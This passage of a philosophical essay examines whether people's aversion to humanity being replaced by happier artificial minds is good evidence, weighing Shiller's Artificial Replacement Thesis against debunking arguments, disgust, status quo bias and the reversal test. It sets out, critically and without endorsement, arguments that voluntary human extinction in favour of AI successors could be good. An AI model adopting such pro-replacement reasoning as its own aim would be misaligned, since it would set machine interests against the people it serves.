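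Suppose instead that a single cause produces nearly all the reactions. The cause has a 90 percent chance of being present if replacement would be a serious loss and a 60 percent chance if it would not. Each person has a 95 percent chance of recoiling if the cause is present and a 5 percent chance if it is absent. One person's reaction then raises the onlooker's credence that replacement would be a serious loss from 50 percent to just over 59 percent. If she questions a million people and finds that about 95 percent of them recoil, she becomes practically certain that the cause is present, but her credence rises only to 60 percent because the cause's presence is only weak evidence of a serious loss.

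Intuitions that share a cause can still be reliable. People all over the world agree that agony is bad, presumably because they have all felt pain and noticed what it is like. Because their judgements have the same source, asking a million people adds little evidence to asking one, but that one person's judgement is already reliable. Repeating a poll with a larger sample would therefore do less to strengthen the case against replacement than finding people with different religions, cultures and attitudes to technology who reach the same judgement for apparently different reasons.

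### Shiller's argument for replacement

The aversion also has to be weighed against the arguments for replacement. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), Derek Shiller makes two assumptions that he does not try to prove. One is that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish, including consciousness, the capacity for happiness, creativity and the ability to form relationships. In a footnote he briefly argues that it should be possible to build creatures that act as humans do, because neurons control behaviour and engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do. He admits that whether such creatures would have experiences is debatable, but he thinks there would be considerable pressure to conclude that they did.

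Shiller also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to make these creatures without humanity's defects. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result, people grow old and ill, want things they can't have, give in to temptations they later regret, and treat each other cruelly. He sees no reason why every intelligent being must have these faults.

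He adds to these a moral principle, the Future Beneficence Principle, which requires people to greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. He defends it by comparing it with the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which more readers will already accept. That principle forbids people to benefit themselves in ways that harm future generations far more. Both principles apply even if the action changes who will exist.

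The words about who will exist are there because of a philosophical puzzle called the nonidentity problem. A country that burns coal for a century affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who later suffer from the changed climate would never have been born under a cleaner policy. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say that burning the coal harmed them, but most people still think it was wrong.

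Shiller asks what could make it wrong to leave future generations worse off but acceptable to decline to make them better off. One possible answer is the difference between doing harm and allowing it. He is suspicious of that distinction and thinks much of its appeal comes from the difference between intending a bad result and merely foreseeing it. That difference can't separate his two principles, because neither is about anyone's intentions.

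Shiller also does not think it helps to distinguish lowering people's well-being from failing to raise it. A policy that changes who will exist does not raise or lower any particular future person's well-being, and only determines whether the world will contain a happier group or a less happy one. A duty not to choose the less happy group then looks much like a duty to choose the happier one. Shiller adds that almost every policy with distant effects will do some harm. If people had special reasons to avoid harm and no comparable reasons to provide benefits, they might have to reject policies whose results were good on the whole.

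A critic could accept what Shiller says about coal and still reject his principle. Perhaps it is wrong to bring about lives that fall below a decent standard when better ones were possible. The coal policy would then be wrong, but nobody would have to choose excellent lives over good ones. A policy's benefits could also excuse its harms without people being obliged to pursue every available benefit. Shiller's defence shows that benefits to the future must have some weight, but his argument works only if they have enough weight to favour the end of humanity.

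Shiller also argues that human lives are far from the best possible, and that well-designed artificial creatures could come much closer. Because land, energy and raw materials are limited, sustaining humans uses resources that could sustain happier beings instead. He compares this to Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, according to which parents who can choose among possible children should choose the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller thinks that if an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, its being made of silicon doesn't matter morally.

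His conclusion, which he calls the Artificial Replacement Thesis, is that once people can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than human lives and who use resources more efficiently, they should bring about the extinction of the human race and devote the resources to those creatures. In another footnote he says that extending the thesis to all animal life on Earth would be about as plausible, because animals suffer so much in the wild.

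Shiller limits the thesis in ways that remove much of what people find frightening about succession. He does not want anyone to impose extinction by force, and nobody would have to commit suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, or the next generation could be artificial. The last humans need not be lonely, since they would have one another and their artificial descendants for company. Shiller leaves open whether humanity is obliged to do any of this, and allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may permit people to have natural children. He claims only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

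Shiller's proposal is therefore close to the voluntary case, and an opponent can't answer it by pointing to murder, coercion or unconscious machines. She might, however, dispute that the last humans would lose little. He judges the loss mainly by whether they would be comfortable, but someone who cares more about the future of her family and culture than about her own comfort could live pleasantly to the end and still lose what mattered most to her.

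Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfection gives human lives depth, because people can take little pride in a success that could not have been a failure. He agrees that obstacles can make lives better, but finds it very unlikely that humans have the ideal amount of misery. Parents do not teach their children to manage money badly so that they will value solvency more later. If some imperfections are good for creatures to have, designers could include them, even ones as specific as a gambling problem or a series of failed romances.

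Another objection is that medicine and genetic engineering could improve humans instead. Shiller replies that designing good lives from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies and minds that were not designed for repair. He thinks this is especially so because human traits depend on complicated interactions between genes and environment. Even perfected humans would need food, space and property, and artificial creatures might need much less of all three.

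The last objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller thinks that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that an efficient artificial population could leave more of the Earth to nature. He also doubts that it is fair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety. He suggests that people could keep a token number of humans in small communities, which is a significant concession because humanity would then survive. This possibility could also help opponents identify what they object to. If a few thousand contented humans on a reserve would remove their aversion, they were troubled by the extinction of the species. Otherwise, they object to humans losing their central place in the world.

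These objections are all attempts to explain what would be lost. Shiller expects many readers to recoil without having any such explanation, and he finds their attachment to humanity understandable. But he doubts that anyone can give a weighty justification for it, and likens it to bias in favour of one's own race or sex. On Huemer's view, an intuition already provides some justification, and the lack of a supporting argument does not defeat it. People can recognise a friend's face, for example, without being able to say how. Still, a loss as great as the one opponents have in mind ought to be easier to describe than a face, so if every description fails under examination, opponents have some reason to trust the intuition less.

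### Running the argument in reverse

Shiller grants that sceptics may read his argument as a reductio, in which an unacceptable conclusion shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false. He sees three natural places to disagree. First, sceptics could say that artificial minds are impossible, or that nobody could ever know whether someone had created one. He thinks this is very reasonable, especially the point about knowledge, but it doesn't settle the moral question, and a better understanding of minds might remove the doubt. Second, they could say that human beings have a value that is hard to replace. One candidate is naturalness, since no machine could be the product of undirected natural forces, but he considers it arbitrary to treat naturalness as so important. Third, they could deny that people owe much to future generations, which he calls an extreme view with few adherents.

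The reductio is easier to assess if the argument has a definite number of premises. One can divide it into five:

- People can create conscious artificial minds.
- Such minds can have much better lives than humans.
- Replacement would cost living people little.
- People should greatly benefit future generations when the cost to themselves is low, whoever those generations turn out to be.
- Humans have no value that happier successors could not replace.

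Suppose someone gives each of the five premises a probability of 90 percent and treats them as independent. The probability that all five are true is then about 59 percent (0.9⁵), so she can find every premise highly plausible and still be only a little more confident than not that the argument works. The premises are probably connected, because someone who is mistaken about machine consciousness is likely to be mistaken about how well machines' lives can go. But if each premise has a probability of 90 percent, the chance that all five are true must lie between 50 and 90 percent, however they are connected.

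The remaining 41 percent is the probability that at least one premise is false, not the probability that replacement would be bad, because a conclusion can be true even if an argument for it fails. For example, people might owe nothing to future generations, but replacement might still be good for the sake of the wild animals whose land humans take. If she gave the conclusion a 50 percent chance of being true when at least one premise is false, her total credence in it would be nearly 80 percent.

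Rejecting a factual premise counts even less against Shiller's thesis, because the thesis is about what people should do once they can create artificial creatures with better lives. If they never can, the thesis will never apply, but it may still be true. Someone who says that machines will never be conscious has therefore given a good reason not to worry about Shiller's proposal without explaining what would be wrong with it.

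The calculation also works in the other direction. Suppose a reader accepts that the five premises together entail the conclusion, but is 80 percent sure that the conclusion is false. To be consistent, she can be at most 20 percent confident that all the premises are true. If she spreads her doubt evenly over five independent premises, her confidence in each falls from 90 to about 72 percent. The reductio looks attractive because she can keep a strong intuition with only a modest drop in her confidence in each premise.

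But the aversion is no reason to doubt most of these premises, because how people feel about a future isn't evidence about whether silicon can support consciousness or how much land an artificial population would need. If the reader takes the three factual premises as given and is still 80 percent sure that replacement would be wrong, she has to doubt the two moral premises. If she doubts them equally, her confidence in each falls to about 45 percent. She must then think both that people more likely than not lack a strong reason to benefit future generations, and that humans more likely than not have some value that happier beings could not replace. Or she can keep one of these premises at 90 percent and reduce the other to about 22 percent.

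She also needs a good reason to be 80 percent sure. If she starts from even odds, the aversion must have a likelihood ratio of 4 to get her there. Suppose people would be 90 percent likely to recoil from a replacement that really was a serious loss. They would then have to be less than 23 percent likely to recoil from one that was not. That seems hard to believe, since people are nervous even about robot pharmacists.

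### Successors for a dying humanity

Considering successors who would displace nobody can help show which of the moral premises the aversion counts against. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose creating artificial successors only as a fallback, in case climate change or incurable viruses make human extinction unavoidable. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that people should try to preserve humanity, so they are not successionists in the usual sense. If preservation fails, they would like to save part of what made humanity valuable.

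Lavazza and Vilaça imagine humanoid robots as successors. Some would learn to imitate particular people, as a robot does with a sick girl in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Each of these robots would receive a person's memories as stories, images and sounds, and would copy that person's character, tastes and posture. Other robots would draw on the knowledge and experience of humanity in general instead of copying one person. An algorithm would decide which people to copy and which traits to pass on, because Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that the world's many cultures could agree on this by voting. They suggest that people could vote to leave the decision to the algorithm.

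Robots of this kind would probably not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think such robots could still have a value between that of a tool and that of a person. The robots could add to knowledge and behave well towards each other, and one day they might restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings like humans. If they succeeded us, human extinction would destroy only some of the value humans embody, rather than all of it.

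In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Erler raises practical doubts about the plan. The effort might be better spent on preventing extinction, and a hostile superintelligence that caused extinction could easily prevent the successors from being built too. But his main question is how valuable the resulting world would be. He asks how many people would want a much longer life if they had to spend the extra years like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything they did, even if they acquired encyclopaedic knowledge or became superb at chess. He thinks few would. He also imagines a world where unconscious systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, make continual progress in science and culture with no conscious being to notice, and asks whether that world would have much value.

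Erler also uses intuitions as evidence, and the sleepwalker intuition has an advantage over the ordinary aversion to machine successors. The story involves no machines or deaths, so fear of robots and horror at killing can't explain people's answer. They would therefore be less likely to give that answer if unconscious achievement were valuable, which gives the answer a higher likelihood ratio. Someone might still reply that people refuse only because they imagine missing the pleasure of playing chess, and that this shows more about what they want for themselves than about what is good in the world.

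Erler's intuition, however strong, counts only against successors that lack consciousness. He says the value of a world of conscious AI systems that had inherited humanity's better qualities would be less open to question. Shiller assumes that the successors are conscious, so a reader can agree with everything Erler says about sleepwalkers and still accept Shiller's argument. The following table separates the cases.

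| | Successors are conscious | Successors feel nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity is dying anyway | Erler finds their value less open to question | Lavazza and Vilaça think some value would survive, and Erler doubts it |
| Humanity could continue | Shiller favours replacement | None of these authors defends replacement |

An opponent of succession can learn about her aversion by moving down the left-hand column. If conscious successors repel her even when humanity is doomed, she probably thinks their lives would have little or no value, or she doesn't really believe they are conscious. If she would welcome them in that case as better than an empty planet, she has granted that they have value, so her aversion to Shiller's proposal must come from what humanity would be giving up.

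Few people object to a public health programme that will make the next century's inhabitants happier, even though it will also change who those inhabitants are. The intuition against machine successors therefore probably does not come from a general opposition to the Future Beneficence Principle. If someone accepts this exchange among humans and rejects it only when the happier beings are machines, her intuition counts against the last of the five premises, that happier successors could replace all the value humans have.

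Even then, she may not be making a judgement about value. *Why I am not a successionist* grants that being glad of AI successors would be understandable if humanity's end were inevitable, but rejects choosing that end. Its reason is a biologically ingrained preference for one's own kind, like the preference that would stop anyone from exchanging their family for smarter, kinder and happier people. A mother can refuse that exchange because she wants to keep her own family, without thinking that the other people's lives are worse or that the world would be worse with them in it. The aversion is evidence against Shiller's premise only if it includes the further intuition that a world without humans would be worse, whoever is making the comparison.

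## Whether the causes of the aversion discredit it

An opponent of succession who appeals to her intuition is trusting whatever produced it. Successionists say she should not, because they trace the aversion to disgust, the strangeness of artificial minds or an evolved loyalty to one's own kind.

### The form of the argument

Philosophers use debunking arguments against many kinds of belief, including beliefs about God, colour, time and mathematics. According to Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, they all move from a premise about what explains certain mental states to a negative assessment of those states. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, divides the evolutionary version into three steps:

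- Causal premise: people believe a claim about value because it seems true to them, and evolution explains why it seems true.
- Epistemic premise: evolution does not track the truth about value.
- Conclusion: people are not justified in believing the claim.

A process tracks the truth if the beliefs it produces depend on what is true, as what a person sees usually depends on what is in front of her. The argument about evolution can also be made about any other cause that fails this test.

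Kahane takes an example from the philosopher Tim Mulgan about Robert Nozick's imagined machine, which would give people whatever pleasant experiences they wanted for the rest of their lives. Most philosophers think it would be a mistake to plug in, and conclude that pleasure is not the only thing that matters. Mulgan points out that many undergraduates find this unconvincing, and that few of them go on to graduate school, let alone a career in philosophy. Philosophers might therefore agree with one another even if the undergraduates were right.

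A debunking argument doesn't show that a belief is false, because someone who answers a question by tossing a coin may still get it right. If a debunking argument against the aversion succeeds, people are equally likely to feel the aversion whether or not it is warranted. The likelihood ratio is then one, and people should return to the credence they had before they took the aversion into account.

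Derek Parfit reached the same conclusion about people's attitudes to time. Most people would rather have had a great pain in the past than have a smaller one in the future. Parfit thought this attitude was irrational and saw that evolution could explain it, but he did not think the explanation proved it irrational. He concluded only that people would have the attitude even if it were unjustified, so the fact that it is universal is no reason to think it justified. Kahane thinks such an explanation can undermine a belief more than Parfit allowed, because if only intuition could support the belief, discrediting the intuition leaves it with no justification.

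The likelihood ratio falls to one only if the cause is equally likely to be present whether or not succession would be a loss, and the truth has no other way of influencing how people react. A successionist will find the second condition hard to establish. Suppose a bias unconnected with the truth has some chance of producing the aversion by itself. When the bias doesn't produce it, people judge replacement on its merits, and are 90 percent likely to recoil if it would be a serious loss and 10 percent likely if it would not. The table shows how confident someone should be that replacement would be a serious loss after learning that people recoil, if they started at 50 percent. The figures are again invented.

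| Chance that the bias produces the aversion by itself | Chance of the aversion if replacement would be a serious loss | Chance of the aversion if it would not | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 20% | 92% | 28% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 90% | 99% | 91% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

A 50% chance that a bias is at work is enough to remove about two thirds of the rise in credence. The debunker therefore does not have to prove that nobody ever recoils for a good reason, but he does have to show that his proposed cause produces the aversion and is as unconnected with the truth as he says.

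### Disgust

Some philosophers think people should trust their disgust. Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, called for a ban on human cloning in a 1997 essay, soon after the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep. In the law-review version, *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) admits that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. In crucial cases, however, he thinks repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. He asks whether anyone can give an adequate argument for the horror people feel at father-daughter incest, eating human flesh, rape or murder, and he thinks the lack of one does not make the horror suspect. Kass concludes that widespread revulsion is prima facie evidence of a violation, which stands unless rebutted, and that the whole burden of argument falls on those who call the revulsion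 timidity or superstition.

Kass's examples support him less than they seem to. Rape and murder horrify people, but people can also explain why they are wrong: both do terrible things to someone who has not consented. Incest between consenting adults is a better example because many who condemn it struggle to say why. But it is also the example where a sceptic is most likely to doubt that the horror proves anything. People have felt revulsion at harmless things too, as many white Americans once did at marriages between black and white people. To judge how reliable revulsion is, we would need to know how often people feel it at harmless things as well as at terrible ones, and Kass lists only terrible ones.

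Kass denies that people recoil from cloning because it is new. A friend tested this by having him imagine that humans had always reproduced asexually and that someone had just invented sex. The friend asked whether Kass would then have to defend asexual reproduction as natural. Kass replied that human life, and even the higher forms of animal life, could never have existed without sex. Even if this is true, it doesn't settle how the imagined people would have felt about sex. If they would have recoiled from it as he recoils from cloning, such reactions are poor evidence about either practice.

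Kass also gives reasons for his repugnance: cloning would confuse the child's sense of identity, turn procreation into manufacture, and give the cloners a kind of despotic power over the cloned. The charges of manufacture and despotism are more serious for machine successors than for clones, because a cloner copies existing genes, while the designers Shiller imagines would choose their creatures' characters in detail. Kass objects to making successors to order, not to successors as such, since he describes having a child as saying yes to one's own "demise" and "replacement". But this objection is mainly about how the makers would treat what they made. It could justify forbidding the project without showing that the resulting world would be worse than a human one.

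The philosopher Mary Midgley made a more modest case for the "yuk factor". In *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000), she held that repugnance sometimes comes from legitimate objections, which people can in time spell out, weigh, and accept or reject, so they should not dismiss it at the outset as mere feeling. Kass thinks the wisdom in repugnance may stay partly beyond reason, while Midgley treats the feeling as a reason to look for an objection. Eckl, who applies her approach to the breeding of farm animals, treats rationality as something that well-ordered emotion may achieve, not as emotion's opposite. On that view, calling the aversion emotional is not a criticism of it.

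Midgley's approach gives the aversion a good deal of weight at first, and less the longer people search without finding an objection that would justify it. For most kinds of succession, people have found objections, such as that it involves killing, loss of control or successors that feel nothing. None of these applies to voluntary replacement by happier conscious beings, and opponents have had more trouble finding an objection that does. Their aversion has therefore lost the most weight in this case, which matters most to the philosophical dispute.

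*Reasons reflection and repugnance*, a direct reply to Kass, sets a stricter standard, on which wise people prefer an intuition to reflective thought only if they have developed it through reflection, training and experience, and remain willing to let reflection correct it. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, because she has seen many patients and learned what happened to them. Someone who has spent years thinking about domination may likewise recoil, without going through the arguments again, from a plan to put machines in charge. But they cannot have checked that reaction against outcomes as the nurse has, because nobody has watched one intelligent species give way to another and found out whether it was a loss.

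All this assumes that disgust affects what people judge to be wrong, which May (2016) doubts in *Repugnance as Performance Error*. Earlier critics called disgust morally irrelevant, and he argues that it is psychologically irrelevant too. He suggests that disgust acts on moral judgement much as fatigue does, as an outside influence that causes mistakes without reflecting what people understand about morality. *The Limits of Appealing to Disgust* (May 2018) concludes that disgust is typically an effect of moral judgement and not its cause, though by itself it sometimes slightly strengthens a belief that a person already has.

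If May is right, Kass cannot treat disgust as a source of moral insight. But a successionist can't debunk the aversion by tracing it to disgust either. People would find machine successors disgusting largely because they already thought succession was bad, and the successionist would still have to explain why they thought so. The uploading experiments also suggest that disgust plays only a small part.

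The critics' arguments about consent, control and machine consciousness also don't depend on disgust. *Human nature and the transhuman* (2023) takes another basis for objecting from Martha Nussbaum, who strongly opposes Kass's use of emotion as a guide to ethics. Under her "capabilities approach", justice depends on what people are able to do and be, for example whether they can live in good health, form attachments and play. The paper argues that this approach supports an idea of human essence, which can set limits on transforming humanity without relying on mere bias.

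That argument applies better to posthuman successors than to machine ones. Turning a human into something without the central human capabilities might deprive her of a good life, but building a machine from scratch does not transform anyone. The machine might also have every capability on Nussbaum's list, and then her approach would give people a reason to welcome it as an equal.

A successionist who wants to discredit the aversion therefore needs a better explanation of it than disgust. Roache and Clarke, in *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance*, think the debate over enhancing humans has reached an impasse, largely because one side wants to honour intuitions about the special value of being human even when nobody can find reasons for them. They accept that intuitions are often a reliable guide, but not in all circumstances. So it matters what circumstances people are in when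 they think about successors.

### Unfamiliar minds

People's intuitive sense of how objects move works well for throwing stones and loading baskets but fails for things that are very small or very fast. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) fear that common-sense ethics also fails outside familiar cases. It developed in a world where only humans could reason at a human level, and where humans differed from one another within fairly narrow limits. Artificial minds could fall far outside those limits.

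Schwitzgebel and Garza expect ordinary moral judgement to give wrong, contradictory or unstable answers about cases such as a mind that can divide and merge at will. One day it splits into a million people, each with its memories, and each claims unemployment benefit. The next day all million vote for its favourite candidate, and the day after that they merge back into one person, who now has all the money. Equal shares and equal votes seem obviously fair among beings who cannot do this.

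People's reactions also depend on features that have no moral importance. Schwitzgebel describes watching ASIMO, a small walking robot made by Honda, at Disneyland. It had big dark eyes, danced and kicked footballs, and by the end of the show he would have been very reluctant to shoot its head off, though he assumes it felt no more than a laptop does. People could also make the opposite mistake and care too little about a conscious machine because it was ugly or shaped like a box. Some of the aversion to machine successors may be a response to how people imagine they would look, which has no bearing on whether their lives would go well.

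The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene compares the moral mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and work well for the scenes the manufacturer anticipated, while the manual mode is slow but can handle any scene. Moral feelings are like automatic settings that genes, culture and personal experience have adjusted by trial and error. Greene thinks it would be a miracle if these feelings were right about a problem that played no part in any of that trial and error, so people should rely more on deliberate reasoning for such problems.

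But reasoning needs premises, and Schwitzgebel and Garza doubt that ethics has, or will have, any that could replace intuition the way relativity does in physics. People can ignore their intuitions about fast objects because relativity has passed many tests, whereas every ambitious moral theory depends on starting points that people find attractive for cultural and evolutionary reasons. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine someone who proposes to turn most of the solar system into "hedonium", whatever material produces pleasure most efficiently, which would kill everyone. Philosophers reject the theory that would require this partly because the result seems so clearly wrong. If such judgements are untrustworthy so far from ordinary life, perhaps people really should die for the sake of hedonium and are too attached to old ways of thinking to see it. Schwitzgebel and Garza don't endorse this conclusion,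 but use it to show how little people would have left to settle the matter if they stopped trusting intuition.

Unfamiliarity is therefore a reason to suspend judgement rather than dismiss the aversion. Even if people's feelings are unreliable here, a successionist needs a more reliable way of judging such cases to conclude that replacement would be no loss. Shiller offers his principle about benefiting future generations, but readers are likely to have human generations in mind when they accept it. When he applies it to artificial creatures, he too relies on moral judgement outside the range in which anyone has tested it.

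Unfamiliarity also comes in degrees. Schwitzgebel and Garza are sure it would be a moral disaster to create large numbers of AIs as self-aware and capable of suffering as humans, and then torture, enslave and kill them for trivial reasons. Nobody has met such an AI, but everyone knows what suffering is, and that is enough for a confident judgement.

Succession is likewise partly familiar and partly new. People have long experience of children taking over from parents, languages dying out, and stronger groups displacing weaker ones. The last of these gives them good reason to be wary of powerful newcomers, so the aversion may be a reliable warning about the dangers of actual machines. It is less useful for judging voluntary replacement by newcomers who threaten nobody. People have no experience of heirs who are both different in kind from their makers and happier than them, and this is also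 the case the two sides disagree about.

### Evolution and the value of happiness

Evolution is the broadest of the three explanations because it may lie behind both disgust and distrust of newcomers. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* sets out the debunkers' challenge, which is that evolution shaped people's attitudes about value as well as their eyes and ears, but there is no reason to think it would have made those attitudes accurate. Evolution favoured good eyesight because an ancestor who couldn't see the edge of a cliff was likely to fall over it. But mistakes about what is ultimately valuable did her no such harm, as long as they helped her to raise children.

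A preference for one's own family is easy to explain by natural selection. Relatives share many genes, so a gene that makes people protect their relatives also protects copies of itself. Loyalty to a wider group may have evolved because group members helped one another. A preference for the whole human species is harder to explain, since our ancestors did not have to choose between humanity and its successors. It is more likely a by-product of narrower loyalties, partly shaped by culture.

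The preference would be no more trustworthy if it were a by-product, because, as Kahane observes, by-products and random genetic drift have even less connection with moral truth than useful adaptations do. He adds that the debunker does not need to know which evolutionary story is correct, as long as some such story is likely to be. But the argument assumes that people have strong innate dispositions towards the belief. It is uncertain whether they have such dispositions towards the aversion, because support for banning sentient AI varies widely between surveys. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, criticises philosophers who treat such empirical details as irrelevant.

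Such explanations may also be incomplete. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that if there are moral truths, and people sometimes hold a belief because they have recognised one, then explaining that belief only by genes and upbringing is as incomplete as explaining a mathematician's belief in a theorem that way. An opponent of succession who has thought hard about the arguments can say that her reasons explain her belief better than her ancestry does. Guzmán's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *The Epistemic Limits of Evolutionary Debunking*, argues that even if the evolutionary claims are all true, they raise a narrower challenge than debunkers suppose. To conclude from a belief's causes whether it is justified, one needs further philosophical premises.

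Some debunkers use evolutionary explanations to discredit only some moral intuitions. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but they would not push someone onto the track to save five. Greene suggests that pushing provokes a strong reaction because violence at close quarters is ancient, whereas killing by pulling a lever is recent. Peter Singer says it has no moral importance that a way of killing was already possible a million years ago. A successionist can similarly question whether shared ancestry matters morally.

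Singer's answer is plausible, but it is a moral judgement that he did not get from biology. An evolutionary explanation of the aversion does not show that shared ancestry is unimportant, and people who already know that it is unimportant do not need the explanation to discredit the aversion.

Sharon Street has given evolutionary debunking its most general form, as a dilemma for those who think that value is independent of anyone's attitudes. As Kahane sets it out, they can say that natural selection led people towards the truth about value, which is biologically implausible, or that selection had no relation to the truth, in which case most beliefs about value are probably mistaken. Street concludes that value depends on attitudes. Kahane notes that evolutionary debunking has no force against someone who already agrees with her, so whether it threatens the aversion depends partly on whether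 Street is right about value.

Street's dilemma applies to other evaluative beliefs as much as to the aversion. Animals that enjoyed injuring themselves left few descendants, so people would probably think that pain was bad whether or not it was. Kahane counts the beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad among the most obvious targets for evolutionary debunking. Shiller's case for replacement depends on these beliefs, because it rests entirely on the claim that the successors would be happier.

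Kahane sees three possible results. The table applies them to succession.

| Beliefs about value that evolution undermines | The aversion | The value of the successors' happiness |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps its weight as evidence | Keeps its support |
| All | Loses its weight | Loses its support, and the case for replacement fails |
| Some | Loses weight if it is among them | Loses support if it is among them |

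The second result would not support successionists, because someone who accepted it would have no justified belief that humanity should continue or that anything should replace it. Kahane mentions that this result might be avoidable, because the argument may also undermine the standards of good reasoning, and so undermine itself.

Successionists therefore need the third result, one that discredits the aversion but not the value of happiness. Kahane thinks this result is possible, because values differ too much between cultures for evolution to explain all of them directly. But he expects very many values to be discredited, and he doubts that those left would resemble any existing moral theory. They might exclude well-being and instead form an elevated kind of perfectionism, the view that excellence is what matters. That would suit successionists who care more about greater minds than about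 happier ones, but the value of excellence is open to the same kind of challenge. Roger Crisp suggests that people value accomplishment apart from pleasure only because early societies that did so outperformed the rest.

A successionist may reply that although evolution explains why fire hurts, people learn that pain is bad by being in pain, so they do not need to trust evolution to know it. Kahane considers a similar reply, that people are surer it is wrong to set fire to cats for fun than they are of any premise in a sceptical argument. He warns that this feeling of certainty might itself have a debunking explanation. Even if the reply succeeds, a person learns from pain at most that her own pain is bad for her. Shiller needs the much larger claim that happiness among strangers who do not yet exist is worth the end of humanity.

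Singer believes that reason can bridge this gap by extending concern from a person's own circle to everyone. Kahane answers with a story about a man who counts the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his own grass is nothing special, so he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too. In the same way, if evolution discredits people's concern for their own kin, extending that concern to machines does not make it more credible. A person who starts from the badness of her own agony has a stronger starting point, because pain at least seems to matter when she feels it, but she still has to show why everyone's pain should matter to her.

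David Enoch has defended attitude-independent value in another way. He assumes that survival is usually good. Evolution makes creatures value whatever helps them survive, so many of their beliefs about value will be true, even though evolution did not favour those beliefs for being true. A successionist could similarly assume that pleasure is good, and explain why evolved beliefs about pleasure are mostly correct. An opponent could assume that the survival of humanity is good in itself, and vindicate the aversion. But both sides already accept that pleasure is good, while they dispute whether humanity has special value, so Enoch's method helps the successionist more in an argument between them. This advantage only prevents the opponent from defending the aversion by assuming that it is correct, and gives nobody a reason to think the aversion incorrect.

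A successionist who wants to discredit the aversion without also discrediting the value of happiness would do better to look for causes that affect only the aversion, such as fear of dangerous machines, doubt about whether machines are conscious, and the ugliness of the robots people imagine. If the aversion disappeared without these causes, nobody would have to give up the belief that pain is bad. If someone still felt the aversion without them, the broad evolutionary argument would be the only one of these arguments left against it, and that argument would count equally against the value of the successors' happiness.

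## Whether the aversion is only resistance to change

A successionist can discredit the aversion without appealing to evolution, by arguing that people dislike succession because it would change the world they know, and that they would dislike it just as much if it were an improvement. Psychologists and philosophers call this kind of mistake status quo bias. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define it as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs, and propose two tests for detecting it.

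One study they cite asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. The customers were in two groups, one with a much more reliable supply than the other, and most people in both groups preferred what they already had. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2 percent chose to keep it and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable arrangement that the other group had. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3 percent chose to keep it and 5.8 percent chose the reliable one.

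### The reversal test

Suppose a safe and affordable genetic treatment could raise everyone's intelligence. Some people think the results would be bad on balance, because cleverer people might get bored more quickly, compete more fiercely or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord would ask them whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence instead. Nearly all of them would probably say no, and would then have to believe that human intelligence is at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse.

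At a local optimum, a small change in either direction makes things worse. Most levels are not local optima, so it would be a coincidence if humanity's present level were one. Anyone who rejects both an increase and a decrease therefore needs to explain why the present level is so good. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

Sometimes there is a good reason to keep a trait as it is. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to ideal, because natural selection would have removed worse ratios. Making everyone four inches taller would have no obvious benefit, and people would have to redesign clothes, buildings and vehicles. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever children they get. He may pass the test in another way, since he seems to think it would be better if parents had less influence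 over their children's traits than they have now.

Someone might also say that greater intelligence would be better but not worth the upheaval of getting there. Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is partly a response to this. They imagine that a poison gets into the water supply, where nobody can remove it, and will cause everyone mild brain damage. A gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the loss, and they say people should surely take it. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone cleverer than people are today. It would be absurd to pour more poison into the water to prevent this. But if it is good to let intelligence rise then, it is hard to see why it would be bad to use the therapy to produce the same rise in a world that never had the poison.

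### Swapping humans and machines

Both tests fit succession badly because they are meant for quantities that can go up or down by small amounts, such as intelligence or lifespan. The nearest equivalent here is the share of the world's conscious minds that are machines. That share is probably zero and can't go any lower, so there is no opposite change to consider. It also wouldn't be a strange coincidence if zero were the best value, as it is for lead in drinking water.

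Replacement is also a very large change, and Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for large changes. Someone who rejects both doubling and halving human intelligence only has to believe that a good level lies somewhere in that wide range.

A successionist can still ask a similar question. Suppose a flourishing civilisation of conscious machines had always lived on Earth, and could freely choose to die out so that less happy humans could take its place. Would that be an improvement? If an opponent of succession says yes, she favours humans even when the machines were there first, so she is not just attached to whatever exists. She may be partial to humans, but that is a different charge. If she says no, she rejects replacement in both directions, and her aversion begins to look like the electricity customers' preference for the supply they already had.

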